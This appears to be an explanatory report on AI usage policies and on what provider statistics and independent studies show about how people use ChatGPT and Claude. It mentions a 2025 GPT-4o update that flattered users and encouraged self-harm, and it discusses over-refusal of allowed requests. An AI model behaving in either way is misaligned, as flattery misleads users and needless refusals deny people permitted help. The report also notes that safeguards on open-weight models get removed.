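# How large AI services are used, what their providers refuse, and what this shows about usage policies

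## What usage policies are and what evidence could inform them

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their AI models on their own servers. People reach the models through apps such as ChatGPT and Claude, or through an API (application programming interface), which lets other companies' software send requests to a model and receive answers. These are centralised AI services. Every request passes through the provider's machines, so the provider can log it, filter it or cut the customer off. A usage policy, also called an acceptable use policy, sets rules on what customers may do with the service. Klyman explained in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) that developers make these rules binding by putting them in their terms of service or in a model's licence, and reserve the right to punish violations, for example by limiting queries or banning an account.

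The rules change often. The changelog of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) lists fourteen updates since February 2021, the latest in force since 20 November 2026. Outsiders have found it harder to learn what the rules achieve. Klyman reports that in 2023 all ten leading developers in a Stanford transparency survey disclosed which uses they permitted and prohibited. Only three disclosed how they enforced the rules, and only two gave users any justification when they enforced them.

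### Why a host can enforce its rules

An open-weight model is one that anyone can run by downloading its weights, the numbers that training produces. Its developer can write the same rules as OpenAI but has few ways to enforce them. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a host can do: monitor use, limit the rate of requests, detect unusual activity, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and withdraw the model. Once someone downloads the weights, the developer can no longer do any of these things for that copy.

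In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that the company could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million downloads a month. The paper adds that users can switch off any filter that comes with downloaded weights, and that people have already retrained thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, many users will lack the skill or incentive to do this, and the concern is highly motivated malicious actors.

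In 2024, Chinese military researchers used Meta's Llama model for a tool named ChatBIT, although Meta's terms prohibited military use. Meta called the use unauthorised in a Reuters story that Daily Maverick (2024) carried, but it had limited ways to respond because the model was public. Still, Klyman argues that most companies and individuals are not bad actors and may follow a clear policy even if nobody enforces it.

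Which of the two arrangements applies depends on who runs the model. A cloud company that hosts an open-weight model can police its own customers, but not people who run the same files at home. Hosting also determines where evidence comes from. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) suggests that open-weight developers, who cannot directly observe how people misuse downloaded models, monitor abuse of comparable proprietary services and infer it from that.

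### One question through four layers

When people talk about what an AI company "allows", they may mean its written policy, the model's trained behaviour, the filters around the model, or the company's action against accounts. Suppose a user asks for the maximum amount of a particular painkiller that an adult can take in a day.

The written policy applies to the customer. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy* dates to 12 November 2026, recommending a medication or its dose is a high-risk use, which the provider allows only on conditions. A qualified person must review the recommendation before it reaches the patient, and the patient must be told that AI was involved. These conditions don't apply to general information about how a treatment works, such as a page of standard dosing facts, but a pharmacy whose chatbot tells a particular patient how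 much to take needs a pharmacist to review the answer first. OpenAI likewise forbids customers to build or offer tools that give other people tailored advice requiring a licence, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. Both companies also forbid using their services to facilitate suicide. How these policies treat a question about a dose therefore depends on who is asking, for whom, and why.

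The model usually cannot check any of this and has to base its reply on the text it receives. The companies describe the behaviour they want in separate documents. OpenAI does so in its Model Spec, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls its formal framework for model behaviour, and Anthropic does so in a constitution for Claude. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) mentions a doctor asking about maximum doses as a case where an unverified claim can still make a request more credible. It also proposes imagining that 1,000 different users send the same message and choosing the reply that works best across all of them. This exercise favours answering a question about a painkiller's limit, because most people who ask are presumably in pain or looking after somebody who is, the figure is on the packet, and knowing it helps to prevent accidental overdoses. The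 exercise can also favour a refusal, in which the model or a filter declines a particular request. Anthropic writes that Claude should decline some tasks even if only one sender in a million could use the help to harm others.

Declining to answer the painkiller question would probably be an over-refusal, meaning a refusal of a request that the policy allows. Anthropic counts poor answers to medical questions "out of excessive caution" among the model's failures. Stating the wrong dose is a different failure, and a ban on harmful uses does not prevent it. In an earlier version of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) classed incorrect medication dosages as errors of execution, separate from the harm a model does by following a harmful instruction.

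Filters work outside the main model. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes classifiers, models that label messages, which detect particular policy violations during a conversation. When a classifier flags a message, the system can add instructions that steer the reply or, in a narrow set of cases, stop it. The painkiller question should pass on its own, but after ten messages about hopelessness it may suggest a risk of self-harm. A 2026 OpenAI post on context in sensitive conversations describes work on recognising self-harm risks that only become clear over time. Filters also make mistakes and cover some legitimate work. Anthropic's policy therefore states that a block does not by itself indicate a violation, so the number of blocked replies does not measure the number of violations.

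Providers consider a customer's conduct as a whole when deciding whether to act against an account. A business could send thousands of harmless-looking questions through the API and break the policy by selling the answers as unlicensed dosing advice. Anthropic investigates patterns of violations and may warn the customer or slow, suspend or terminate the account. OpenAI also withdraws access, and lets customers appeal. Anthropic tells Claude that it need not act as the last line of defence, partly because these later safeguards exist.

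Confusing a provider's written policy with its model's behaviour leads to wrong conclusions about what the provider refuses. In October 2025 OpenAI reworded its policy on tailored legal and medical advice, and some lawyers celebrated what they took to be a ban. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025) reported that ChatGPT still drafted contracts for anyone who asked. OpenAI said that the model's behaviour had not changed, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's behavior on medical and legal topics stays the same*. A lawyer interviewed by Bloomberg Government thought the wording was meant to shift responsibility to the user. If so, the clause could serve that purpose even if ChatGPT never refused a request for such advice.

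### What a drafter needs to know

Anyone drafting a usage policy needs to know which uses are common. If many people ask dosing questions, for example, a rule that causes even a small rate of mistaken refusals will turn away a lot of people.

People drafting a usage policy also need to know which uses cause harm, and how much. Anthropic's constitution lists considerations they can use: how likely, severe and reversible the harm is, how many people it affects, whether they consented, and how vulnerable they are. A common use isn't necessarily harmful, and some of the worst harms come from uses that very few people attempt.

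Providers also have to tell harmful uses from legitimate ones. This is hardest with dual-use requests, which can serve lawful or harmful ends. For example, a request to find flaws in software looks much the same whether the person means to repair them or to break in. When the text of a request does not reveal its purpose, a provider can ask for evidence about the person. Under verified access, the provider loosens safeguards for customers whose identity and purpose it has checked. Anthropic runs such programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences.

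Finally, evidence about what a ban would change could inform a policy. If the information is already easy to find, for example on a product's packet, refusing to give it prevents little. If a comparable open-weight model exists, a banned user can switch to it, and Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models trail the most capable models by only 6 to 12 months. A ban can still slow people down, deter those who care about rules, and give the provider grounds to close an account. But Klyman notes that enforcement may require close monitoring of users, which puts their privacy at risk, and may increase false refusals.

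No single body of evidence covers all of this.

| Evidence | What it can answer |
|---|---|
| Providers' usage statistics | What share of a service's traffic goes to each kind of task |
| Independent logs and surveys | Whether the providers' picture holds up when somebody else collects the data |
| Policy texts | What a provider forbids or allows on conditions, and when it changed the rule |
| Disputes | Which rules customers, governments or the public fought over, and whether the provider gave way |
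| Enforcement counts | How often a provider banned accounts, granted appeals or reported child sexual abuse material to NCMEC, the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children |
| Investigations, including threat reports (providers' accounts of misuse that they investigated and stopped) | How particular offenders worked, and what the AI contributed |
| Controlled tests | How often a model refuses prepared requests that it should refuse, and others that it should answer |

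### Prevalence and denominators

Prevalence is the share of all messages, conversations or users that falls in a given category. Social media companies worked out much of the method for measuring it before chatbots existed. Meta's *Prevalence* defines the measure for Facebook and Instagram as estimated views of violating content divided by estimated total views. At a prevalence of 0.20%, 20 of every 10,000 views are of violating content.

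How common a use of an AI service appears depends on whether it is measured as a share of users, conversations or messages. Suppose that a million people use a service in one week, that each holds ten conversations of five messages, and that 10,000 of them ask one dosing question each. Then 1% of users asked about a dose, but only 0.1% of conversations and 0.02% of messages included such a question. Comparing one provider's share of users with another's share of messages would therefore be misleading.

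A count with no denominator is even less informative. Meta's *Content actioned* gives the example of spammers posting the same malicious link 10 million times. When Meta detects the link and removes every post, its enforcement count rises sharply because the attack was crude and easy to catch. The increase does not show that enforcement improved or that many people saw the spam. The number of accounts an AI provider bans can likewise rise because of more misuse, more customers, a better detector, or one persistent offender opening accounts in bulk.

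The number of moderation decisions, even as a share of total traffic, doesn't show how many of them were right. Davy, in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, criticizes the reports that European law requires of online platforms for this reason, and asks that they include precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged items that break the rule, and recall is the share of rule-breaking items that the system flags.

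Both matter most when the thing sought is rare. If p is the true prevalence, r the recall, and f the share of innocent conversations that a classifier flags by mistake, then

flagged share = r × p + f × (1 − p).

If 100 of a million conversations break a rule, the true prevalence is 0.01%. A classifier that catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags one in a thousand innocent conversations will flag 90 real violations and about 1,000 innocent conversations. The flagged share is then 0.109%, nearly eleven times the true prevalence, and only about 8% of the flagged conversations are real violations. If the classifier wrongly flags two in a thousand instead, the flagged share almost doubles, even though users' behavior has not changed. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* similarly warns that conversations suggesting psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking are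 so rare that small differences in measurement can significantly change its reported estimates.

Human reviewers can check a random sample instead, but rare violations are hard to measure this way too. If reviewers read n conversations and find no violations, they can say with 95% confidence only that the true share is below roughly 3/n. After finding none in 10,000 conversations, the true share could still be as high as about three in 10,000, which would be 30,000 violations a day on a service with 100 million daily conversations. For this reason, Meta publishes only an upper limit for its rarest categories.

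Prevalence also doesn't measure harm, since a thousand questions about painkillers may hurt nobody. Facebook (2018) expressed the total impact of violating content as the number of times it is viewed multiplied by the impact of each view. It found views relatively easy to count and impact much harder to gauge. Impact is even harder to gauge for an AI service, because the person harmed by a reply is often not the person who reads it. For example, a single conversation that produces working malware can hurt thousands of people who never see the conversation.

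## What providers' own statistics show people doing

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish statistics on what people do with their models, mainly to inform debate about AI and the economy. The two main sources on ChatGPT are *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), which classifies messages from 2024 and 2025, and OpenAI Signals, a public dataset that OpenAI (2026) introduced in February and promised to update quarterly. For Claude, Anthropic publishes a series of reports called the Economic Index. A policy drafter can learn a lot from these sources about ordinary use. They are much weaker evidence about misuse, partly because the companies leave out some users' messages and partly because of the categories they sort the rest into.

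### Counting uses without reading the chats

Chatterji and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, wanted to classify ChatGPT messages without anyone reading them. They drew a random sample of about 1.1 million conversations held between May 2024 and June 2025 and picked one message at random from each. OpenAI's logs were already a sample, taken at a rate that varied over time, so the researchers weighted the messages to match the true volume.

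A language model called Privacy Filter then removed personal details, and a second model, gpt-5-mini, labelled each message. The second model also received up to ten earlier messages, because many messages mean little alone. The paper gives the example of a user who types "10 more" after asking for cultural activities to do with teenagers.

The classifier follows written instructions to label the last message as work if it seems likely to be part of a job, and as non-work otherwise. The instructions include "rewrite this HR complaint" as an example of work and "does ice reduce pimples?" as an example of non-work. The classifier follows other instructions to sort messages by topic, by intent (asking for information, wanting something done, or just expressing a view or feeling), and by 332 work activities from O*NET, the US government's database of occupations.

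The researchers could not check the labels on ChatGPT messages without reading some of them, so they used WildChat, a public collection of conversations with another company's chatbot, whose users had agreed to share them for research. People labelled a sample of these conversations, and the researchers report that these labels correlate highly with the model's. That is good evidence that the classifiers apply the instructions much as a person would, at least on WildChat, but ChatGPT's users may write about other things and in other ways. Human readers are also guessing, since the person with the HR complaint could be helping a friend.

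The last step is to publish only totals for groups. To compare occupations, the researchers used employment data on about 130,000 users. An outside vendor held the data, and the researchers could query it only for pre-approved totals. The vendor released no figure for a group of fewer than 100 users. If the sample had contained 99 anaesthetists, they would have been counted only as part of a broader group, such as medical professionals.

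Signals adds another safeguard, differential privacy, which means adding random noise to the figures so that nobody can work backwards from them to a particular message. Say that OpenAI wants to publish the share of a month's messages that came from users with typically masculine first names. It counts the messages from masculine names, M, and those from feminine names, F, adds a separate random number to each count, and publishes

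(M + Z₁) / (M + Z₁ + F + Z₂).

In the notes to the first release, OpenAI explains how large the noise terms Z₁ and Z₂ have to be. A single message could affect one count in each of 21 sets of figures, with a weight of at most 1.5 each time, so it could move the counts, taken together, a distance of at most √(21 × 1.5²), or about 6.87. A larger distance requires more noise, as does a smaller privacy budget, ε. Apart from a tiny allowance for exceptions, adding or removing one message can change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε. The first release used ε = 2, which makes that factor about 7.4. For July to September 2026, OpenAI lowered ε to 1, which makes it about 2.7, according to Rijo's *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (2026), an article in the advertising trade publication PPC Land. The noise barely affects a topic with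 hundreds of thousands of messages, but it makes figures for small groups less reliable, and the latest release leaves out any with 100 or fewer weighted requests.

Anthropic's early work on Claude used a method called Clio. As Chatterji and colleagues describe it, Clio also runs automated classifiers over large collections of conversations, but it sorts them into thousands of topics, while the ChatGPT study used 24. The two companies also checked their labels differently. Anthropic's researchers examined 100 flagged and 100 random real conversations by hand. This tests the classifier on the service it is meant to measure, but gives users somewhat less privacy. The sample is also small enough that if the labels were right in 90 of the 100 random conversations, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 83% to 94%.

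For the January 2026 edition of the Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) had Claude answer more specific questions than in earlier editions about anonymised transcripts from November 2025, such as whether the user was working, studying or doing something personal. Each edition up to then had relied on seven days of conversations. For the June edition, Anthropic switched to sampling some conversations every day, and the results show why a single week can mislead. On 14 April, the day before the US tax deadline, requests about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. Two days later they had dropped sharply. Estimates of how many people a rule on tax advice would affect could therefore differ greatly between two samples taken a fortnight apart.

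### What people do with ChatGPT

People on ChatGPT's consumer plans sent about 451 million messages a day in June 2024 and 2.6 billion a day a year later. Chatterji and colleagues estimate that the share unrelated to work rose from 53% to 73% over that year. Work messages still more than tripled, from 213 million to 716 million a day, while other messages grew eightfold. Most of the shift toward non-work use came from existing users changing their habits rather than from new kinds of people signing up.

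Practical guidance, seeking information and writing together made up nearly 80% of use. Practical guidance is advice that depends on the user, such as tutoring or help with a car that won't start. Tutoring and teaching accounted for 10.2% of messages. Seeking information covers facts that are the same for everyone. In the paper's example, a runner who asks for the Boston Marathon's qualifying times is seeking information, while one who asks for a training plan wants practical guidance. About two-thirds of writing requests were to edit, translate or otherwise change text the user had supplied. Computer programming accounted for 4.2% of messages.

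Practical guidance made up about 29% of messages, or some 760 million a day at June 2025 volume. If a filter wrongly blocked one in a thousand of them, it would turn away about 760,000 harmless requests a day.

OpenAI's Signals data run to September 2026. The third version, which OpenAI released on 26 October, classifies a million messages a month. Rijo's *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (2026) examines all 24 of its files. Practical guidance has been the largest topic in every month since March 2025. In *ChatGPT Data*, Southern (2026) put information-seeking at about one message in five, close to writing's share, and noted that it had grown less than earlier data suggested.

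| Share of consumer ChatGPT messages | Chatterji and colleagues, mid-2024 | Chatterji and colleagues, mid-2025 | Signals, July 2024 | Signals, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 29% | 29% | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Writing | 36% | 24% | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Technical help (programming, maths, data analysis) | 12% | 5% | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Multimedia | 2% | 7% | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| Not related to work | 53% | 73% | 48.4% | 67.8% |

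Within Signals, the share of non-work use rose by almost 20 percentage points. The 67.8% for September 2026 in the bottom row is not comparable with the study's 73% for June 2025, because OpenAI restated the earlier months for the new version and the series no longer lines up with the study. The lower figure therefore does not show that people went back to using ChatGPT for work.

Differences in sampling may explain part of the gap. Chatterji and colleagues took one message from each conversation, so a two-message chat about dinner counted as much as a 40-message session on a business plan. Signals samples messages, so the longer session is 20 times as likely to contribute one. If work conversations tend to run longer, Signals will show a larger share of work use. The study also dropped users who said they were under 18, while Signals keeps only accounts that have declared an age of 18 or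 over, so it leaves out adults who never gave their age.

Even the restated figures show large differences between customers. Rijo reports that about three-quarters of requests on the free plan had nothing to do with work in September 2026, compared with 57.6% on Go, a cheap paid plan. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that users were more than twice as likely to ask ChatGPT to complete a task or make something in work messages as in other messages. Rijo's *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions* (2026) reports that making decisions was the largest category of work use in the United States when sorted by job activity, at 21.6% of requests. That category is relevant to rules on consequential decisions, such as whom to hire, but most of the decisions in it are presumably more mundane.

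A new feature can quickly change what people do with an AI service. Multimedia, which covers making and analysing images and other media, jumped as a share of ChatGPT use in April 2025, when OpenAI added new image generation, and stayed higher after the initial excitement faded. OpenAI released another image model in April 2026. It reported that multimedia made up 7.8% of messages worldwide in the second quarter of that year, and more than one in ten in Brazil and Colombia. By September the share was 8.8%. Multimedia was 2% of use in 2024, when a rule about pictures of real people seemed marginal. Such a rule now applies to a much busier part of the service.

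### What people do with Claude

Claude's users have looked more like programmers from the start. The first Economic Index, which Anthropic published in 2025, matched 37% of conversations to computer and mathematical occupations. In the third edition, that September, Anthropic reported that software engineering was still the most common use in almost every country and US state. In the January 2026 edition, Anthropic counted more than 3,000 distinct work tasks on Claude.ai, its chat service. The ten most common made up 24% of conversations, and most of the common tasks involved coding.

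The January edition also compares Claude.ai, which Anthropic (2026) treats as a record of consumer use, with Anthropic's own API, which it treats as mostly a record of business use. It distinguishes augmentation, in which a person learns something, gets feedback or works through a task with Claude, from automation, in which Claude does a task, such as translating a document, with little input from the user. Augmentation made up just over half of conversations on Claude.ai, whereas automation dominated the API.

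This contrast matters to a drafter who wants to attach conditions to a use. Requiring a qualified person to check medical advice is fairly natural when a doctor is drafting a letter in a chat window. But a business using the API may pass the answers straight into other software, where nobody reviews them unless the business has added a review step.

By June 2026 Anthropic was reporting on more products, including Claude Code, a coding agent, and Cowork, which also carries out longer tasks. In chat and Cowork together, Anthropic classed about 35% of conversations as personal on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. Weekend use shifted from business letters and slide decks towards emotional support, medical questions and investment advice. The personal share also rose at weekends in Claude Code and the API, but it was lower than in chat and Cowork throughout the week.

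The June edition introduced a classifier for what Claude produces in a conversation. Explanations were the most common output, at 17% of chat and Cowork conversations, followed by documents and reports at 15% and guidance at 11%. Code and other technical work made up only about a sixth. People most often got a document when they used Claude for work, and an explanation or a recommendation when they used it for personal purposes. More than 80% of the conversations that produced creative writing, guidance or recipes were personal. Plans and translations split almost evenly between work and private life, so it is often hard to tell from the type of output alone whether the user is a business, a professional or somebody planning a holiday.

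The one-sixth figure leaves out Claude Code, where much of the coding now happens, so it doesn't show that Claude's users had lost interest in coding. In the same report, computer and mathematical occupations still accounted for roughly 30% of Claude usage. Both numbers are right, but anyone quoting either as "the share of coding" would need to say which products it covers and whether it counts tasks or outputs.

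### Why the companies' figures disagree

Programming made up 4.2% of all ChatGPT messages in the 2025 study and 33% of work-related Claude conversations in Anthropic's research from the same year. Among work-related ChatGPT messages, all technical help, including maths and data analysis, came to just over 10% in July 2025. The gap is therefore closer to threefold than eightfold when only work-related use is compared.

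Much of the remaining difference comes from who the customers are. Chatterji and colleagues cite an estimate that ChatGPT had more than ten times as many visitors as Claude in April 2025. A service that large will include more people who want a recipe or help with homework. The users also differ by sex. Rijo found that, among ChatGPT users whose names OpenAI could classify, those with typically feminine first names sent 51.8% of requests in September 2026. Women made up 12% of the 9,700 people whose survey answers Anthropic linked to their use of Claude. The survey overrepresents frequent users and people who like to answer surveys, so it probably doesn't describe Claude's customers precisely, but it is hard to believe that the two populations are alike.

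The companies also include different products in their statistics. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans but excludes business accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The company warns that this probably underrepresents business and technical use. Chatterji and colleagues suggest that technical help fell in ChatGPT because programmers had moved to the API, to code editors with built-in AI and to agents such as Codex. If they are right, the fall from 13.5% to 4.6% in Signals mostly reflects programmers moving to these other tools, and a drafter who concluded from it that OpenAI's models rarely write code would be wrong.

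Usage statistics also depend on what the provider counts. Anthropic compared how people produced blog posts and articles in its different products. The median conversation took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat and Cowork, while the median Claude Code session contained a single human prompt. Counting conversations gives the two equal weight, but counting human messages gives the first 13 times as much. As agents take over longer tasks, message counts will therefore make them look like a shrinking share of use even as they do more of the work.

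Measuring use by computation would change the ranking again. In work-related chat and Cowork conversations, building an app took more than three times as many tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) as the median conversation, while a typical explanation took about a fifth of the median. For a policy on spam or fraud, the number of finished outputs might be the most useful measure, because one request can produce a thousand messages to victims.

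Category names can also mislead, because OpenAI's topics describe what the user wants, while Anthropic's new categories describe what Claude produced. "Practical guidance" was 28.1% of ChatGPT messages and "guidance" was 11% of Claude conversations, but this doesn't show that ChatGPT's users want more advice. For example, OpenAI's instructions classify a question about how black holes work as tutoring, which is part of practical guidance, but Anthropic would presumably count the answer as an explanation.

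### Who is missing from the samples

Chatterji and colleagues left out people who used ChatGPT without logging in, users who said they were under 18, users who had opted out of letting OpenAI train on their messages, deleted conversations, and closed accounts, including those OpenAI had banned. Signals has similar exclusions for minors, deleted accounts and people who opted out. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), which tracks how new users' habits develop, also excludes banned users.

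Providers have sensible reasons for these exclusions, most obviously privacy, and the exclusions probably make little difference to the measured share of people who want help with an email. They matter much more to someone writing rules about misuse, because the better a provider is at catching fraud, the rarer fraud will look in its usage statistics. If 1,000 of a million accounts exist mainly to commit fraud, and the provider bans 900 of them before drawing a sample, then 100 of the remaining 999,100 accounts are fraudulent, or about 0.01% instead of 0.1%.

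Opting out may have a similar effect. People who intend to break the rules have a reason to keep their messages out of OpenAI's training data, and so do lawyers, therapists and anyone else with secrets to protect. It is unclear which group is larger, but both send sensitive requests that are hard for a usage policy to classify as allowed or forbidden. A sample without them could therefore give wrong estimates of how often such requests come up and how many are legitimate.

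The sample excludes minors based on the age they gave, so a 15-year-old who claimed to be 20 is counted as an adult. The statistics therefore can't show what teenagers ask for, and they may slightly distort the picture of young adults aged 18 to 24, who sent 30.6% of requests in September 2026.

The largest gap in OpenAI's data is business customers. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) says that leaving out Codex and the company's enterprise and education products understates use at work and in education. The consumer data also exclude the API. Yet many conditions in usage policies concern businesses that build tools for other people, such as a pharmacy chatbot whose advice a pharmacist has to review. Consumer chats are little help in estimating how often companies use a model to give strangers medical or legal advice. Anthropic publishes figures for its API, but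 only for traffic that comes to it directly.

### Why an economic taxonomy can hide breaches

The topic instructions that OpenAI published with the first version of Signals list labels such as how-to advice, translation, computer programming and creating an image. No label marks a harmful or forbidden request, so these requests are counted under ordinary topics. A question about how to get into a neighbour's house counts as how-to advice, a phishing email as personal writing or communication, and malware as computer programming. One of OpenAI's examples for the image analysis label is "Who is in this photo?", which a student might ask about a portrait in a textbook, or a man might ask to identify a woman he saw on a train.

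The finer list of work activities has the same problem. OpenAI's *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026) describes data on 165 such activities in nearly 100 countries. The O*NET list behind it includes "Prepare mixtures or solutions" and "Investigate individuals' background, behavior, or activities". The first could cover both a pharmacist and a poisoner, and the second both an employer checking references and a stalker. Adding more activities would not help much, because O*NET sorts tasks by the job they belong to, while usage policies depend on the tasks' purpose and consequences.

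Some categories of legitimate use are also too broad for someone drafting a usage policy. The health label covers fitness, beauty and self-care, so a question about the maximum dose of a painkiller can get the same label as "How to do my eyebrows". The classifier has to choose one label, the one most relevant to the last message, so it might instead label the dose question a request for specific information. If the user pastes in a medicine leaflet and asks for a translation, it labels the message as translation. Counting the messages labelled health would miss some questions about medicines and include many about skincare.

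The labels describe requests, so they don't show whether ChatGPT complied. A request for a phishing email would count as writing even if the model refused it. The 2025 study also used a classifier to estimate satisfaction from the user's next message. By July 2025 good interactions were more than four times as common as bad ones. Multimedia had the lowest ratio of good to bad, at 1.7 over the whole period. Some of those dissatisfied users may have been refused, but others will have received a poor image. The good interactions could also include some in which the user got help with fraud.

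Anthropic's classifier for outputs comes a little closer to measuring refusals. It found no output in 7% of chat and Cowork conversations, which could include refusals as well as greetings and chats that led nowhere. Anthropic would need a separate category for refusals to measure them.

Even with a label for forbidden requests, Signals would show only the more common kinds. It samples a million messages a month and leaves out figures based on 100 or fewer weighted requests, so a category must exceed about 0.01% of messages to appear. At June 2025 volume, a kind of request could reach 260,000 messages a day and still be left out.

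## How common sensitive and forbidden requests are

In OpenAI's usage data, a question about a painkiller's maximum dose can get the same label as a question about eyebrows. The best evidence on sensitive requests therefore comes from studies designed to find them. OpenAI and Anthropic ran some of these. In others, university researchers paid people for copies of their chat histories, or offered a free chatbot and published what visitors typed. The estimates vary from 0.01% of messages to 20% of conversations, largely because the studies counted different things.

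### Health, money and the law

ChatGPT lets users download their whole history, so researchers can get real conversations without OpenAI's help. For *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan for their histories and received 202,590 conversations. The share about health ranged from 5.4% in Pakistan to 11.6% in Brazil. The most common health requests were for general information. Questions about symptoms and about living with a condition together made up about a third of health conversations.

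Sehgal, Folk and colleagues (2026), in *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories*, did much the same with 766 people in the United States, Britain and Canada. A model labelled 8.9% of their conversations as health and another 3.5% as mental health. Nobody validated those labels, but the percentages are close to the results from the other four countries.

The share is much larger under a broader definition. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) counted any disclosure of health information and found it in about 21% of about 180,000 ChatGPT conversations. Mentioning one's age while asking for a fitness plan can count as a disclosure. Only 3.62% of conversations revealed highly sensitive details, such as a clinical history or a stigmatised condition.

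The share of health requests is much smaller if only requests for personal advice count. Anthropic analysed a million Claude conversations for people seeking such advice, for example on whether to take a job or leave a relationship. About 6% did, according to the University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice. Is that prudent?* Health and wellness made up 27% of these requests, or about 1.6% of all conversations.

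| What the study counted | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Any disclosure of health information (*Vulnerabilities in Personalization*) | about 21% |
| Conversations about health in four countries (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella) | 5.4% to 11.6% |
| Conversations about health, without mental health (Sehgal and colleagues) | 8.9% |
| Highly sensitive health disclosures (*Vulnerabilities in Personalization*) | 3.6% |
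| Requests to Claude for personal advice on health and wellness (University of Michigan) | about 1.6% |

Which row of the table is relevant depends on the rule. For a rule about storing medical data, the relevant figure is 21%, because even a passing remark about an illness ends up in the provider's logs. A rule about tailored medical advice affects far fewer conversations, and their share is probably closer to the figure in the bottom row.

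Personal finance was the fourth most common subject on which people asked Claude for advice, at 11% of these requests, or about 0.7% of all conversations. Legal problems were not in the top four, so if Anthropic counted them as a separate subject, they were less common than personal finance. These figures cover only people asking what to do about their own lives, so they exclude a solicitor who has Claude draft a contract, and probably a student who wants to know how wills work.

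Roy Chowdhury and Garimella also tried to measure how risky the health answers were. They used Google's Gemini to score ChatGPT's replies from 1 to 7, so that the scoring model and the replies came from different companies. About one in five health conversations included at least one reply that scored 3 or lower, which they class as high-risk. The rate was 33% to 48% for questions about symptoms and conditions and 8% to 12% for general information. This supports treating general information and tailored advice differently, as Anthropic's policy does.

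The risk also depended on what the user had revealed in earlier chats. Advice to fast, for example, may be harmless to most people but dangerous to someone with an eating disorder. When Gemini also received a profile built from the user's previous conversations, the high-risk share rose by 13 to 17 percentage points. These scores are a model's judgement of risk and don't show that anybody was hurt. One researcher read 128 of the high-risk conversations and found a concrete fault in each, but this check could not measure how many dangerous replies Gemini had missed.

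### Emotional support and companionship

Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) covers about 4.5 million conversations on the free and Pro plans from 13 days in April 2025. Claude first removed conversations whose main purpose was to produce content, such as a cover letter or a short story. It then searched the rest for interpersonal advice, coaching, counselling, companionship, and romantic or sexual roleplay. Roleplay counted only if the user had sent at least four messages.

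This left 131,484 "affective" conversations, or 2.9% of the total. Most sought advice or coaching. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations, and romantic or sexual roleplay less than 0.1%. Claude refused or disputed something in fewer than 10% of the supportive conversations, for example when a user wanted dangerous weight-loss advice.

Three people checked Claude's labels on 100 conversations that users had agreed to share, and agreed with Claude about the type of conversation 84.3% of the time, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025). Anthropic also had Claude pick out emotionally significant conversations in a separate sample, excluding content creation. Of these, 86% fell into at least one of the affective categories. The rest often involved medical information, dreams or poetry,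 which Anthropic had deliberately left out of those categories. The 2.9% figure may therefore miss some emotional conversations, such as those with people frightened by a test result.

Research on ChatGPT has found similar figures. In the 2025 study by Chatterji and colleagues, relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of messages. Sehgal and colleagues had participants fill in a standard questionnaire on recent symptoms of depression. Mental health made up an average of 3.1% of conversations among people below the threshold for moderate symptoms, and 5.7% among people at or above it. People with more symptoms also used ChatGPT more between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m. ChatGPT suggested professional help about equally often to both groups, in 16% to 17% of exchanges about health or mental health.

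These low shares do not apply to services that people choose for company. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) examined chat sessions donated by users of AI companions and found that people sought emotional or social support in 80.3% of the sessions and engaged in romantic or intimate roleplay in 68.0%. Other businesses can build such companions on a large provider's API, but Anthropic's study covered only its own chat service. The 0.5% figure is therefore a poor basis for deciding whether a provider needs rules for companion apps.

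Ordinary use may affect people's social lives too. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or a single day. Of these users, 84.4% used AI mainly for productivity. Compared with the one-day group, those who stopped for two weeks became slightly less lonely and spent more time with people, partly because they asked other people for help they would otherwise have got from AI. If that result holds up, a rule on companionship would miss much of AI's effect on loneliness.

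### Why surveys give much higher numbers

Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries and found that 82% had used AI to look up information, 68% had asked it for advice, and 33% had used it as a companion (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). Less than half a percent of Claude conversations involve companionship or roleplay, but that figure is a share of conversations, while Gallup's are shares of people.

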